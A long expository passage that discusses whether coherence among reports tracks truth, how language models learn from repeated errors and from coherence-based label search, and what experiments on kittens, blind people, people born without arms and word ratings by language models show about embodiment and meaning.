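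The definition of independence does matter. Suppose two witnesses come from a group whose members either all tell the truth or all lie, with a one in ten chance that they tell the truth. If they lie, each independently picks one of nine false answers at random. A single report is worthless, since the probability that the reported answer is true stays at 0.1. But two liars would agree only one time in nine, so two matching reports raise that probability to 0.5. Agreement turns worthless reports into evidence here only because there was some chance that the witnesses knew the answer and would give it. If nobody in the group could have known the answer, their agreement would not be evidence for it.

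### Why more coherence can mean less truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even if every witness is independent and somewhat credible. They found pairs of three-statement sets where one set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other is more likely if they are more reliable. A measure of coherence depends only on the contents of the statements, so it ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the witnesses are. Whichever set it ranks higher, that ranking is wrong at some level of reliability.

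Olsson proved a related result in 2005 for two witnesses who say the same thing. On any coherence measure whose value for such a pair can vary with the probabilities, greater coherence sometimes goes with a lower probability of truth. Medical tests give a simpler example, using Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure, which treats agreement as more coherent the less probable its content was beforehand. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who do not. Two independent positive results score 100 on this measure if one patient in a hundred has the disease, but only 2 if half the patients have it. Yet the probability that the patient is ill is about 0.14 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

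These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that coherence is usually misleading. Olsson reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the established measures. Schupbach has shown that coherence does favour truth if enough other conditions stay fixed, though the result becomes less informative as more conditions are fixed. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems matter less to theories of knowledge than many philosophers suppose. Incoherence also remains a useful warning, because if two statements contradict each other, at least one is false.

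### Training text as testimony

A language model's training text resembles the reports of a great many witnesses. Many know something about their subject, and many have copied from one another. A network trained to predict this text learns how often each answer occurs rather than which one is true.

This can be enough. In the first row of the table, a network with the lowest possible loss assigns the true answer a probability of 0.4 and each false one about 0.067. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time, although each witness was right only four times in ten. In the last row, it assigns the misconception a probability of 0.6, so answering the same way makes it wrong every time. The network also has no automatic way to discount copies. If a hundred websites repeat one mistaken article, it learns from a hundred occurrences. Developers can remove exact duplicates,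 but paraphrases are harder to find.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared errors by training small networks on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of problems, a program chose each error at random from about a dozen possibilities. In the other, the program consistently applied a single false rule for each type of problem.

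Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the summed probabilities of all the possible wrong ones. On this measure, a network that only copies frequencies assigns exactly half of the total probability to the correct solution. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading, because such a network has to divide the probability of a random error among all its possible forms. The correct solution would then be more probable than each form even if the network had no bias toward it.

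His network with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time when trained with random errors and 48.8% when the errors followed a consistent rule. The second figure fell slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Smaller networks showed no preference for correct solutions on this set of problems. Networks of a different design, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, preferred the correct solution about 55 to 57% of the time with random errors and about 50% with consistent errors. When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote solutions themselves, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5%.

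So scattered errors lost a small share to the truth, and consistent ones generally lost none. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. It did lose some share, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. When he tried errors that varied from problem to problem but depended on a digit visible in the input, the correct solution fell to about 44% of the total. This could mean that the network favoured the false system or just that it was less confident in the right answer.

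Frequency had a larger effect. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the network preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, that rose to 90%. Krestnikov did not test copied documents, but copying repeats the same error. He found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs. When he replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the text, the networks did no better than chance at preferring the true version of a paragraph.

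This is a single-author preprint about networks far smaller than commercial models. Krestnikov first argued that networks tend to learn the truth because it is easier to compress than scattered errors, but he withdrew the claim when his own controls did not support it. The evidence for his finding about consistent errors is stronger.

### Training a model on labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, show how much coherence can do once a model has learned from text. They wanted to train models to judge answers without telling them which judgments were correct. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a model that has learned only to predict text and a list of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to arithmetic problems. It then searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest score:

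score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given all the other claims and their labels. The number α sets its weight in the score. A contradiction is a pair of labels that cannot both be right, for example if two different answers to one problem are both labelled "true". The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck early on. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels.

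An example from Wen and colleagues shows why freedom from contradiction would not be enough. It includes the claims that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, along with a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The labels can consistently treat either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating as the more harmless options, which illustrates the objection that incompatible systems can be equally coherent. The search settles on honesty and correct code because the pretrained model assigns those labels a higher probability, as a result of the text it learned from.

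The table gives the percentage of correct judgments on new examples after training on different labels:

| Task | Labels chosen for coherence | Labels from GPT-4o | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this arithmetic solution correct? | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (reference) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (reference) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person per example) |
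| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (reference) |

The coherent labels did about as well as the reference labels and better than ordinary human ones. On the blog posts, five human judges were right only about 60% of the time. An older method that relied on logical consistency alone did much worse, scoring 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks. Wen and colleagues also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with the company's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another model trained by the same company judged that comparison, so the result is weaker evidence than the scores on tasks with known answers.

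The result on common misconceptions is perhaps the most surprising, since a network that simply followed the majority of its training text should repeat them. But people also often write about why popular beliefs are wrong, and the larger of the two models tested had presumably learned enough from this to tell misconceptions from facts. Some of the test questions may also have been in its training text, but Wen and colleagues could not check this.

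*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. The pretrained model supplies a prior, and the search finds labels that are jointly probable under it. The search uses no outside labels, but the paper calls the whole procedure "semi-supervised" because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. In terms of the witness model, the pretrained model's separate judgments are partly reliable reports, which the search combines.

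Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the better one contained the word "sun". The model had to decide which poem was better without being told about this preference. Its labels were no more accurate than random guesses. The model could apply a consistent standard of good poetry, but nothing in its training text connected that standard to this reader's taste. It would have needed some examples that the reader had labelled.

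## What bodily action contributes to perception and meaning

In the witness model, agreement among witnesses is evidence only if each witness is at least a little reliable. Many of a person's first reliable reports come from her senses, and defenders of embodiment argue that the senses become reliable only through action. They also argue that people understand words by partly re-enacting what the words describe, that practical skill comes before anything a person can put into words, and that things matter only to a creature that can die. These four arguments are often grouped under the name "embodiment", but they describe different processes and need different evidence.

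### Calibrating the senses by moving

Suppose a kitten takes one step towards a box, and the box's image on its retina becomes a quarter larger. The size of the image is roughly proportional to the real size of the box divided by its distance. The distance before the step was therefore

*d* = *m* × *θ*₂ / (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁)

where *m* is the length of the step and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the sizes of the image before and after it. In this case the box was 1.25 / 0.25, or five, steps away. The kitten does not need to know how big the box is, but it does need to know how far it has moved. If someone carries it the same distance, it sees the same images and has a much poorer idea of *m*. No kitten does algebra, but its nervous system could learn the relation by comparing, over thousands of steps, what it did with how the image changed.

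In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to guide their movements by sight if they saw their surroundings without walking through them. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements also moved a gondola carrying the other, so that both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked later stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did neither reliably, but could do both after about two days of moving freely in the light.

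The tests all measured visually guided movement. A carried kitten may have seen the drop without having learned to guide its legs by sight, or it may have stopped attending to images that its actions never affected. Later work fits the narrower reading that the kittens lacked particular connections between sight and movement. Hein reported that kittens without visual experience cannot learn to guide a paw by sight until they have learned to guide their walking by sight. The connections therefore seem to develop one at a time and in a fixed order.

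Held later studied a human version of the question. In 1688 William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he could suddenly see. In 2011 Held and a team from Project Prakash, which finds and treats curably blind children in India, tested five patients aged 8 to 17. Before surgery, none of them could see shapes. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, they looked at or felt a simple solid shape and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and saw the pair, they were right only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing.

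The team tested three of the patients again with new shapes, one patient only five days after the first test. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* puts their later score at about 80%, although they had received no training in between. The speed of the improvement suggests that the connections in the brain were already largely in place and needed only experience of seeing and touching the same things. A mapping between sight and touch that depends partly on experience has an advantage over a completely innate one, because it can adjust as a child's hands grow.

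This result is not a decisive answer to Molyneux's question. A patient can match two views of a block by comparing corners and edges in flat images, without seeing the block as a solid object. Her failure to match sight with touch could then be a failure of sight. The study also does not isolate the effect of action, because the patients moved about, handled things and saw them during the same period after surgery. It does show that years of skilled touch did not let them recognize shapes by sight straight away.

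Both experiments support the developmental claim that animals and people ordinarily calibrate sight through experience that includes their own movement, but not the constitutive claim that perceiving distance requires a body that moves itself. A camera on a robot could get the value of *m* that the formula requires by counting turns of a wheel, and a creature with two eyes a known distance apart could judge depth without moving. The results also concern perception rather than words, since a patient who could not yet recognise a cube by sight had known for years what a cube was.

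### Re-enacting what words describe

In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a more direct link between the body and meaning. When a girl kicks a ball, the parts of her brain that move her leg, see the ball and feel the impact are active together, and her memory keeps a partial record of this activity. When she later hears the word "kick", some of that record is reactivated. On Barsalou's theory, this partial re-enactment, or simulation, is part of the word's meaning. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* quotes an early version of the idea from the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who in 1874 described the concept of a bell as a set of associated memories of how bells look, feel and sound.

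Trott distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the weak version, people simulate when they understand language, but the simulation may be a by-product. On the strong version, they could not understand language without simulating. Only the strong version implies that a model trained on text lacks something necessary for understanding. Trott also mentions a possibility in between, that children need simulation to understand language and adults have largely replaced it with something faster.

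Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak provided the best-known evidence in 2002. Participants held down a button, read a sentence and judged whether it made sense. To answer yes, they released the button and pressed another that was either nearer to their body or farther away. They answered faster when their movement matched the direction in the sentence, for example when they moved their hand towards their body after reading "Art handed you the pen". Glenberg and Kaschak named this the action-sentence compatibility effect and also found it with abstract sentences such as "Liz told you the story". They proposed that understanding a sentence prepares the movement it describes.

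The effect was large, at 155 milliseconds in the first experiment and 170 in the second, according to *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021). The first experiment had 35 participants and an average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. Several other groups reported similar effects. But eight of the psychologist Megan Papesh's nine experiments failed to produce the effect, and several researchers knew of other unpublished failures.

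Morey and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in 18 laboratories, with Glenberg and Kaschak among the authors. They published their predictions and most details of the analysis in advance. After exclusions they had 1,278 participants, 903 of them native speakers of English. Participants heard 40 sensible sentences mixed with 40 scrambled ones, such as "Art the pen handed you", while a coloured square on the screen showed which button to press for yes. The table gives the native speakers' average time from the start of the sentence until they lifted their finger, in milliseconds:

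| Direction in the sentence | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Towards ("Art handed you the pen") | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Away ("You handed Art the pen") | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If matching directions helped, the top left and bottom right times would be shorter than the other two, but both pairs add up to 3,870.

Morey and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect under 50 milliseconds, or 2.5%, would be too small to be of interest, and that only an effect above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature. Their 95% confidence interval for native speakers ran from −0.6% to 0.4%, roughly ten milliseconds in either direction. The interval for non-native speakers was wider but also well below the 50-millisecond threshold. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. People did respond slightly faster to sentences about movement towards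 them, whichever button they had to press. One proposed explanation is that people give priority to things that approach the body, which would make the body relevant to language without any simulated arm movement.

### The defenders' replies

Glenberg and Kaschak's best reply, made jointly with Morey and colleagues, is that the button task is only one source of evidence, so its failure casts doubt mainly on similar experiments. The failure has no clear implications for brain imaging or for quite different behavioural tasks. Morey and colleagues accept that it weakens the published case for embodied language comprehension. They recommend using more sentences in future experiments, because a small set can make results unreliable.

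The evidence from some other tasks seems stronger. People are faster to move a hand up after a word for something usually high up, such as "cloud", than after one for something low. In *The limits of automatic sensorimotor processing during word processing*, Günther, Press and colleagues (2021) describe this effect as well replicated. It even occurs with invented words, once people have learned them as names for new objects in a high or low position. In *Language Comprehension in the Balance*, people stood or sat on a balance board while they judged sentences about forward or backward movement. The sentences affected how they leaned, although the board moved only sideways. Brain scans show that reading "kick", "pick" and "lick" activates areas similar to those that control the foot, hand and tongue.

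These results support the weak version of the theory. If people can learn to associate an invented word with a high position in a short lesson, their response to the word shows that they have formed the association, but not that they need it to understand the word.

Another reply is that the effect depends on timing. If a simulation takes time to develop, a sentence might slow a matching movement at one moment and speed it up at another. Solana, Escámez and colleagues (2026), in *Action and abstraction*, cite studies that found this pattern. An earlier meta-analysis of the action-sentence effect found a small overall effect and suggested that delay might influence it. Winter, Kaup and colleagues, including Kaschak, are compiling a wider one in *Meta-Analysis of Motor Compatibility Effects in Embodied Language Research*. But a theory compatible with faster responses, slower responses and no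 difference is very hard to refute. To be testable, it has to predict which one will occur after which delay. The Psychonomic Society's *The poverty of the disembodiment of embodied cognition* responds to the related complaint that the theory has too many versions by saying that this always happens in a new venture and that the versions will sort themselves out. Asking critics to wait was fair in 1999, but it is harder to accept after more than twenty-five years of experiments.

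To support the strong version, researchers have to interfere with the parts of the brain that control movement and show that understanding suffers. Trott describes several attempts:

- In a 2003 study, patients with damage that impaired movement were less accurate with action verbs, and patients with damage that impaired vision were less accurate with nouns for visible things.
- In a 2005 study, magnetic stimulation of the brain's arm area made people recognise arm words faster than leg words, and stimulation of the leg area did the opposite.
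- In a 2013 study, people who tapped a rhythm with their hands remembered fewer hand words, such as "clap", while tapping with the feet mainly affected memory for foot words.

The first two studies asked people only whether a string of letters was a word, which is quite different from asking what it means. The third study's result failed to replicate. *No evidence for embodiment* reports a direct replication with 77 participants, more than five times as many as in the original. Its Bayes factor was 91, meaning the results were 91 times more probable if tapping had no such selective effect than if it did.

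Solana and colleagues tested whether bodily action changes meaning, rather than speed or memory. Their participants read a phrase such as "scoring a goal in soccer" and chose the better of two interpretations, one about the movement (kicking a ball into a net) and one about the purpose (getting ahead on the scoreboard). In the first of eight experiments, 90 students tapped a rhythm for 15 seconds before choosing. Those who tapped with their hands chose the purpose 52% of the time for hand actions and 44% for foot actions. Those who tapped with their feet chose it 34% of the time for foot actions and 25% for hand actions. In both groups, tapping seemed to make the movement less prominent when the action used the same part of the body.

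The later experiments gave less clear results. Across all eight experiments, with 880 participants, some results were not significant. After a delay of only 200 milliseconds, the effect reversed, and people preferred the interpretation about movement when they were moving the same part of the body. Solana and colleagues had expected the shorter delay to change the pattern but had not predicted how, and they call their results preliminary. An earlier study by the same group used magnetic stimulation to suppress the hand area directly and found no significant change in people's choices.

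Even a reliable effect of this kind would not establish the constitutive claim that understanding "kick" requires simulating a kick. A student who picks "getting ahead on the scoreboard" understands "scoring a goal" as well as one who picks "kicking a ball into a net". Movement would influence which aspect of the meaning comes to mind first. The evidence so far does not support the constitutive claim, but the developmental claim could still be true, since experiments on how fast adults press buttons are a poor test of how children learn their first verbs.

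### Skill before rules

Barsalou still describes understanding as something that happens inside a person's head when she hears a word. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, writing in 1945, thought that the most basic understanding is the ability to act. His example is an organist who plays an unfamiliar instrument, with more keyboards than his own and the stops in different places. After an hour of practice, he can give a concert. Merleau-Ponty thought an hour was too short to form a new reflex for every key, and he didn't think the organist memorises a plan of the instrument. Instead, the organist sits down, tries the pedals and settles into the instrument, much as people get used to a new house.

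Hubert Dreyfus used this idea against the artificial intelligence researchers of the 1960s and 1970s, who tried to capture expertise in explicit rules. Like Vervaeke, he argued from the regress of rules, and he concluded that no list of rules could replace the skill of a person who has a body, has handled many situations and simply sees what to do in the current one.

Yet in the account of learning that Dreyfus later developed with his brother Stuart, adults often begin with rules. A new driver learns to change gear at a certain speed, and only later does it by the sound of the engine, without thinking of the rule. So the claim that practical ability comes before rules means that a rule is useful only to someone who can already do a great deal, not that every learner starts without rules. A driving instructor, for example, does not have to explain how to sit, look ahead or reach for a lever.

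Dreyfus held that an expert absorbed in action has no thoughts about it, and he gave the example of a baseball player who could no longer make easy throws once he began to think about them. McDowell replied that skilled action can involve concepts without deliberation. A player who throws to first base without deliberating can still say afterwards that he did so because the runner was heading there. Dreyfus's example is compatible with both views, because it shows only that deliberate attention can disrupt a skill.

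Neural networks are a better test of whether skill without rules requires a body. The Othello network learned to make legal moves almost every time without being given any rules. The computer running it carries out arithmetic step by step, but that arithmetic contains no instructions about Othello, just as a brain obeys the laws of chemistry without consulting them. Dreyfus was right that a system can cope without explicit rules for the task. But the Othello network also has no body, so the fact that a skill cannot be reduced to a list of rules does not show that it requires one.

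The Dreyfus brothers anticipated this problem in the late 1980s. They accepted that networks escape the objection to rules, but pointed out that any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and a network may do so in a way that strikes us as absurd. To generalise as we do, they argued, it would have to share our needs, our emotions and a body much like ours. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues illustrates the worry, because it predicted orbits well without arriving at Newton's law. But language models learn from text, which is full of human ways of generalising. People write about stools, benches and tree stumps as things to sit on, and a model can learn to group them as we do without having a body. How much of human generalisation models can learn this way is an empirical question, which the argument about rules does not settle.

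Some skills obviously do need a body. A cyclist who leans at an angle *φ* while moving at speed *v* has to steer along a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 19 metres at four metres per second and just under 5 metres at two. So the rule exists and is quite short. Someone who has memorised it will still fall off a bicycle, while most cyclists have never heard of it. A language model can explain the formula and cannot ride.

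The constitutive claim is therefore trivially true of the skill itself, because riding a bicycle requires a body. But this has little bearing on understanding. A doctor who has never cycled can understand why her patient wobbled at low speed and what the fall did to his wrist. She lacks the cyclist's sense of when the wheel is about to slip, and perhaps some words for it. The developmental claim is broader and more plausible. Children can throw, climb and pour long before they can explain how, and many of their first words are for actions they already perform. Showing whether the words depend on the actions would require comparing children with different physical abilities.

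### What matters to a living thing

The organist wants to give a concert and the kitten wants to avoid a fall. Enactivists think that wanting of this sort is the deepest contribution of the body, and that no amount of skill could replace it. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who developed it in the 1960s, and Evan Thompson gave it a detailed modern form in *Mind in Life* (2007). It proceeds roughly as follows:

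1. A living thing continually replaces its own material. It exists only as long as it keeps taking in what it needs, and if it stops, it dies.
2. Its survival therefore depends on its own activity, which can succeed or fail.
3. So some things are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.
4. An organism that responds to things as good or bad for it finds them significant, and this is the most basic kind of meaning.
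5. Nothing is good or bad in this way for a machine that does not maintain itself, so nothing has meaning for it.

A common illustration is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is food only in relation to organisms that can digest it, so it is not food for a rock in the same solution.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, by drawing in air and melting more wax, and it too can go out, yet nobody supposes that the wax matters to it. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo answer that self-maintenance is not enough, because an organism must also detect that conditions are getting worse and act before it is too late. A bacterium does this when it changes direction as sugar becomes scarcer, while a flame burns until the wax is gone. This answer is reasonable, but it makes mattering depend partly on self-regulation rather than on being alive, and it is less obvious that only living things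 could regulate themselves.

The argument is quite strong as an account of motivation. It explains why an animal does anything at all, and why its goals are its own in a way that a thermostat's setting is not. A language model does not break down food or die if it gives a wrong answer, and its developers chose what its training would reward. Anyone who holds that understanding requires caring about the outcome can therefore cite a real difference between animals and language models.

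The argument explains less about meaning. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble nutrients but that they cannot use. By this argument, such a bacterium has made a mistake, since the chemical does it no good. But the argument doesn't determine exactly what the bacterium was wrong about, because "there is sugar here", "there is food here" and "this way is better" would all lead to the same behaviour and the same failure to find food. Human language makes much finer distinctions, many of which have no bearing on survival. For example, the statement that a certain prime number is the largest below a million is either true or false, even though getting it right doesn't help anyone survive.

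Enactivists reply that people have more to maintain than their metabolism. A pianist also maintains a way of life, with habits, standards and an audience, and a hand injury can end it even if she is otherwise healthy. This makes the account much more realistic. It could explain why hunger strikers risk their lives for a cause, which is hard to do if all value comes from staying alive. But what must maintain itself is now a pattern of activity, and the first premise concerned only the replacement of living material. Defenders therefore need a separate reason to think that such a pattern must belong to a living body.

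Jonas and Thompson also connect life with consciousness. Jonas thought that even the simplest organism has a kind of inwardness, because it has a point of view from which things are good or bad. The step from concern to felt experience is the weakest part of the argument. Bacteria and oak trees regulate themselves, yet few biologists think that either has felt experience. Self-maintenance may give an organism a "point of view" in the sense that some conditions favour it, but this does not establish that the organism feels anything.

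Unlike the claims about kittens or button presses, this one is constitutive from the start. No experiment on people tests it directly, because everyone a psychologist can test is alive and will die. A thought experiment helps a little. Suppose a drug made a woman invulnerable, so that she no longer needed food and could not fall ill. It would be strange to say that she stopped understanding the word "bread" the moment she took the drug. A defender could say that she understands it only because bread once mattered to her, but that turns the constitutive claim into a developmental one. Or the defender could say that things matter to her because she still has friends, projects and curiosity, but then she does not have to be at risk of death.

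## What language supplies when bodily experience is missing

Most adults learned about the world by perceiving, acting and talking at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The contributions are easier to separate in people who have lacked one kind of experience since birth. In an account by the National Eye Institute (2021), the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes a common intuition, dating back to Locke, that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would not understand colour in any depth.

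### What people born blind know about appearance

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found almost the opposite. Blind people sometimes lacked the arbitrary facts, and were less likely than sighted people to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But they agreed with sighted people about how colour works. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. A banana's colour depends on what kind of fruit it is, and a stop sign's on the need for drivers to recognise it, while a car can be whatever colour its buyer likes. The two groups also gave similar explanations and predictions for invented objects, which nobody could have described to them before the study.

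In an earlier study, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people (20 and 35) to rank animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour, though there were smaller differences. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

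The result for colour is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, blind participants tended to judge that bats have the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This inference works less well for colour, since animals of the same kind can differ in colour, as polar bears and brown bears do.

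Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) objected in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that ordinary language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. This suggests a simpler explanation of the gap, that blind people may remember descriptions perfectly well but hear very few that mention an animal's colour. Sighted people know that elephants are grey, but they seldom say so in conversation because the people they talk to already know. The objection is a good one about colour, but it doesn't explain the bats.

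Other studies suggest that blind people also differ from sighted people in how readily they use what they know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour to sort the same items into groups. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did. They also mimed animals less often, but mimed objects that one can handle just as often. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de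 Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

### Being told and working it out

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested the idea of inference more directly by asking how many colours an object has, which people rarely discuss. They chose 30 pairs of manufactured objects with similar shapes. In each pair, having several colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting on the other. For example, they paired a fairy tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Nineteen people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text estimated the number of colours.

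All three gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and the size of this effect did not differ reliably between them. The table shows how well their estimates agreed. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two sets of estimates put the objects in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The first column averages the correlations of individual participants, and the second compares group averages, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

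| Estimates compared | Number of colours | Difference within each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Blind people's estimates also correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how much colour helps each object do its job. This fits the idea that blind people based their estimates on the maker's purpose, but doesn't prove it, because sighted people's estimates followed the ratings just as closely (0.84), and they could have remembered what the objects look like. The participants' explanations are more revealing. A sighted participant said that instruction manuals are usually not too colourful "from my experience", while a blind participant reasoned that a manual would need a single colour to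 be easy to find among other booklets.

GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had never processed an image of a manual, so its explanations are not a reliable guide to how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 uses something like a causal model or draws on a vast amount of text to imitate one, but they conclude that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways.

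### People who have never used arms, and babies who can hardly move

The same approach can test the theory that we understand actions by simulating them in our own motor system. If recognising a movement required this simulation, people who have never had arms should struggle to recognise what others do with theirs. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without normal arms with 27 people of similar age who had typical limbs.

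In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants watched each clip 14 times, first for a third of a second and then for slightly longer each time, and named the action after every viewing. The people born without arms needed a median of 4.3 viewings to identify an action, and the others needed 4.7. The data were six times more probable if the people born without arms were at least as good at the task as the others than if they were worse.

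The second experiment replaced the actor with 12 moving dots of light that marked his head and main joints. The table gives the median number of actions, out of 20, that participants recognised. It excludes one person who was born without legs as well as arms and did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action.

| Dot animations | Born without arms | Typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions, such as fishing | 10 | 14 |
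| Other actions, such as walking backwards | 18 | 17 |

Both groups recognised more than 19 of the 20 arm actions on average when they saw them in ordinary video, so the actions themselves were not hard to recognise. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier tested five of these people and concluded that people can recognise actions by sight without simulation, even from the dots. They changed their minds after testing three more participants and doing a new analysis. They now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight and that simulation helps when the view is poor.

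Two doubts remain about the normal performance on ordinary video. First, not all of the eight people born without upper limbs completely lacked manual experience. Four had at least some fingers, and one had two working hands attached just below her shoulders. Second, people without arms may have developed unusually good vision to compensate. Against the second doubt, Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite a patient with typical limbs whose motor areas wasted away over three years. His ability to perform actions declined, but he still recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people did. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* adds that some people born with paralysed faces recognise other people's expressions efficiently.

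These adults have had decades to find another route to understanding, so babies who can hardly move are a better test of whether children normally come to understand their first words through movement. Spinal muscular atrophy suits this test better than cerebral palsy, which results from damage to the developing brain that may affect language directly. Spinal muscular atrophy causes severe muscle weakness but usually leaves intelligence unaffected. In type 1, the most relevant form here, children gradually lose even the ability to articulate words. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of studies that used a standard vocabulary questionnaire for parents, describes an Italian group of babies with type 1. At eight months, 81% of them had preserved comprehension.

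If babies could learn what words mean only by acting, most of these babies should have understood fewer words than other babies. But an eight-month-old understands very few words, and many of the earliest are names of people and familiar things rather than verbs, so we can't conclude much from the result about how children learn "throw" or "climb". Spatial words such as "behind" would be an even harder test. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* explains that the type 2 form is useful for studying these words because children who have it cannot crawl or walk, though most learn to sit at the normal age. If one of them knows what "behind the chair" means, she did not learn it by walking or crawling. But, like a child who has always used a wheelchair, she can still turn her head, reach for things and watch the room go by when someone carries her.

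### How models rate words

Language models lack all of these experiences. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested which parts of human concepts the models still reproduce. They took about 4,400 English words that people had already rated on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing is, had no explicit link to a sense or a movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it with their hands or torso. The models received the same instructions as the people and rated the words four times.

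The preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reported median correlations between two OpenAI models' ratings of words and the average human ratings. GPT-3.5 had a median of 0.64 on the non-sensory features and 0.35 on the sensory and motor features together, while GPT-4 had 0.77 and 0.57. Both models exceeded 0.90 on how pleasant a word's meaning is. On how much people experience a thing with their feet and legs, GPT-3.5 reached 0.38 and GPT-4 reached 0.58.

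People also disagree with one another, so the published version adds a comparison with individuals. The table shows the number of features on which agreement between a model and a person was not reliably worse than agreement between two people.

| Model | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
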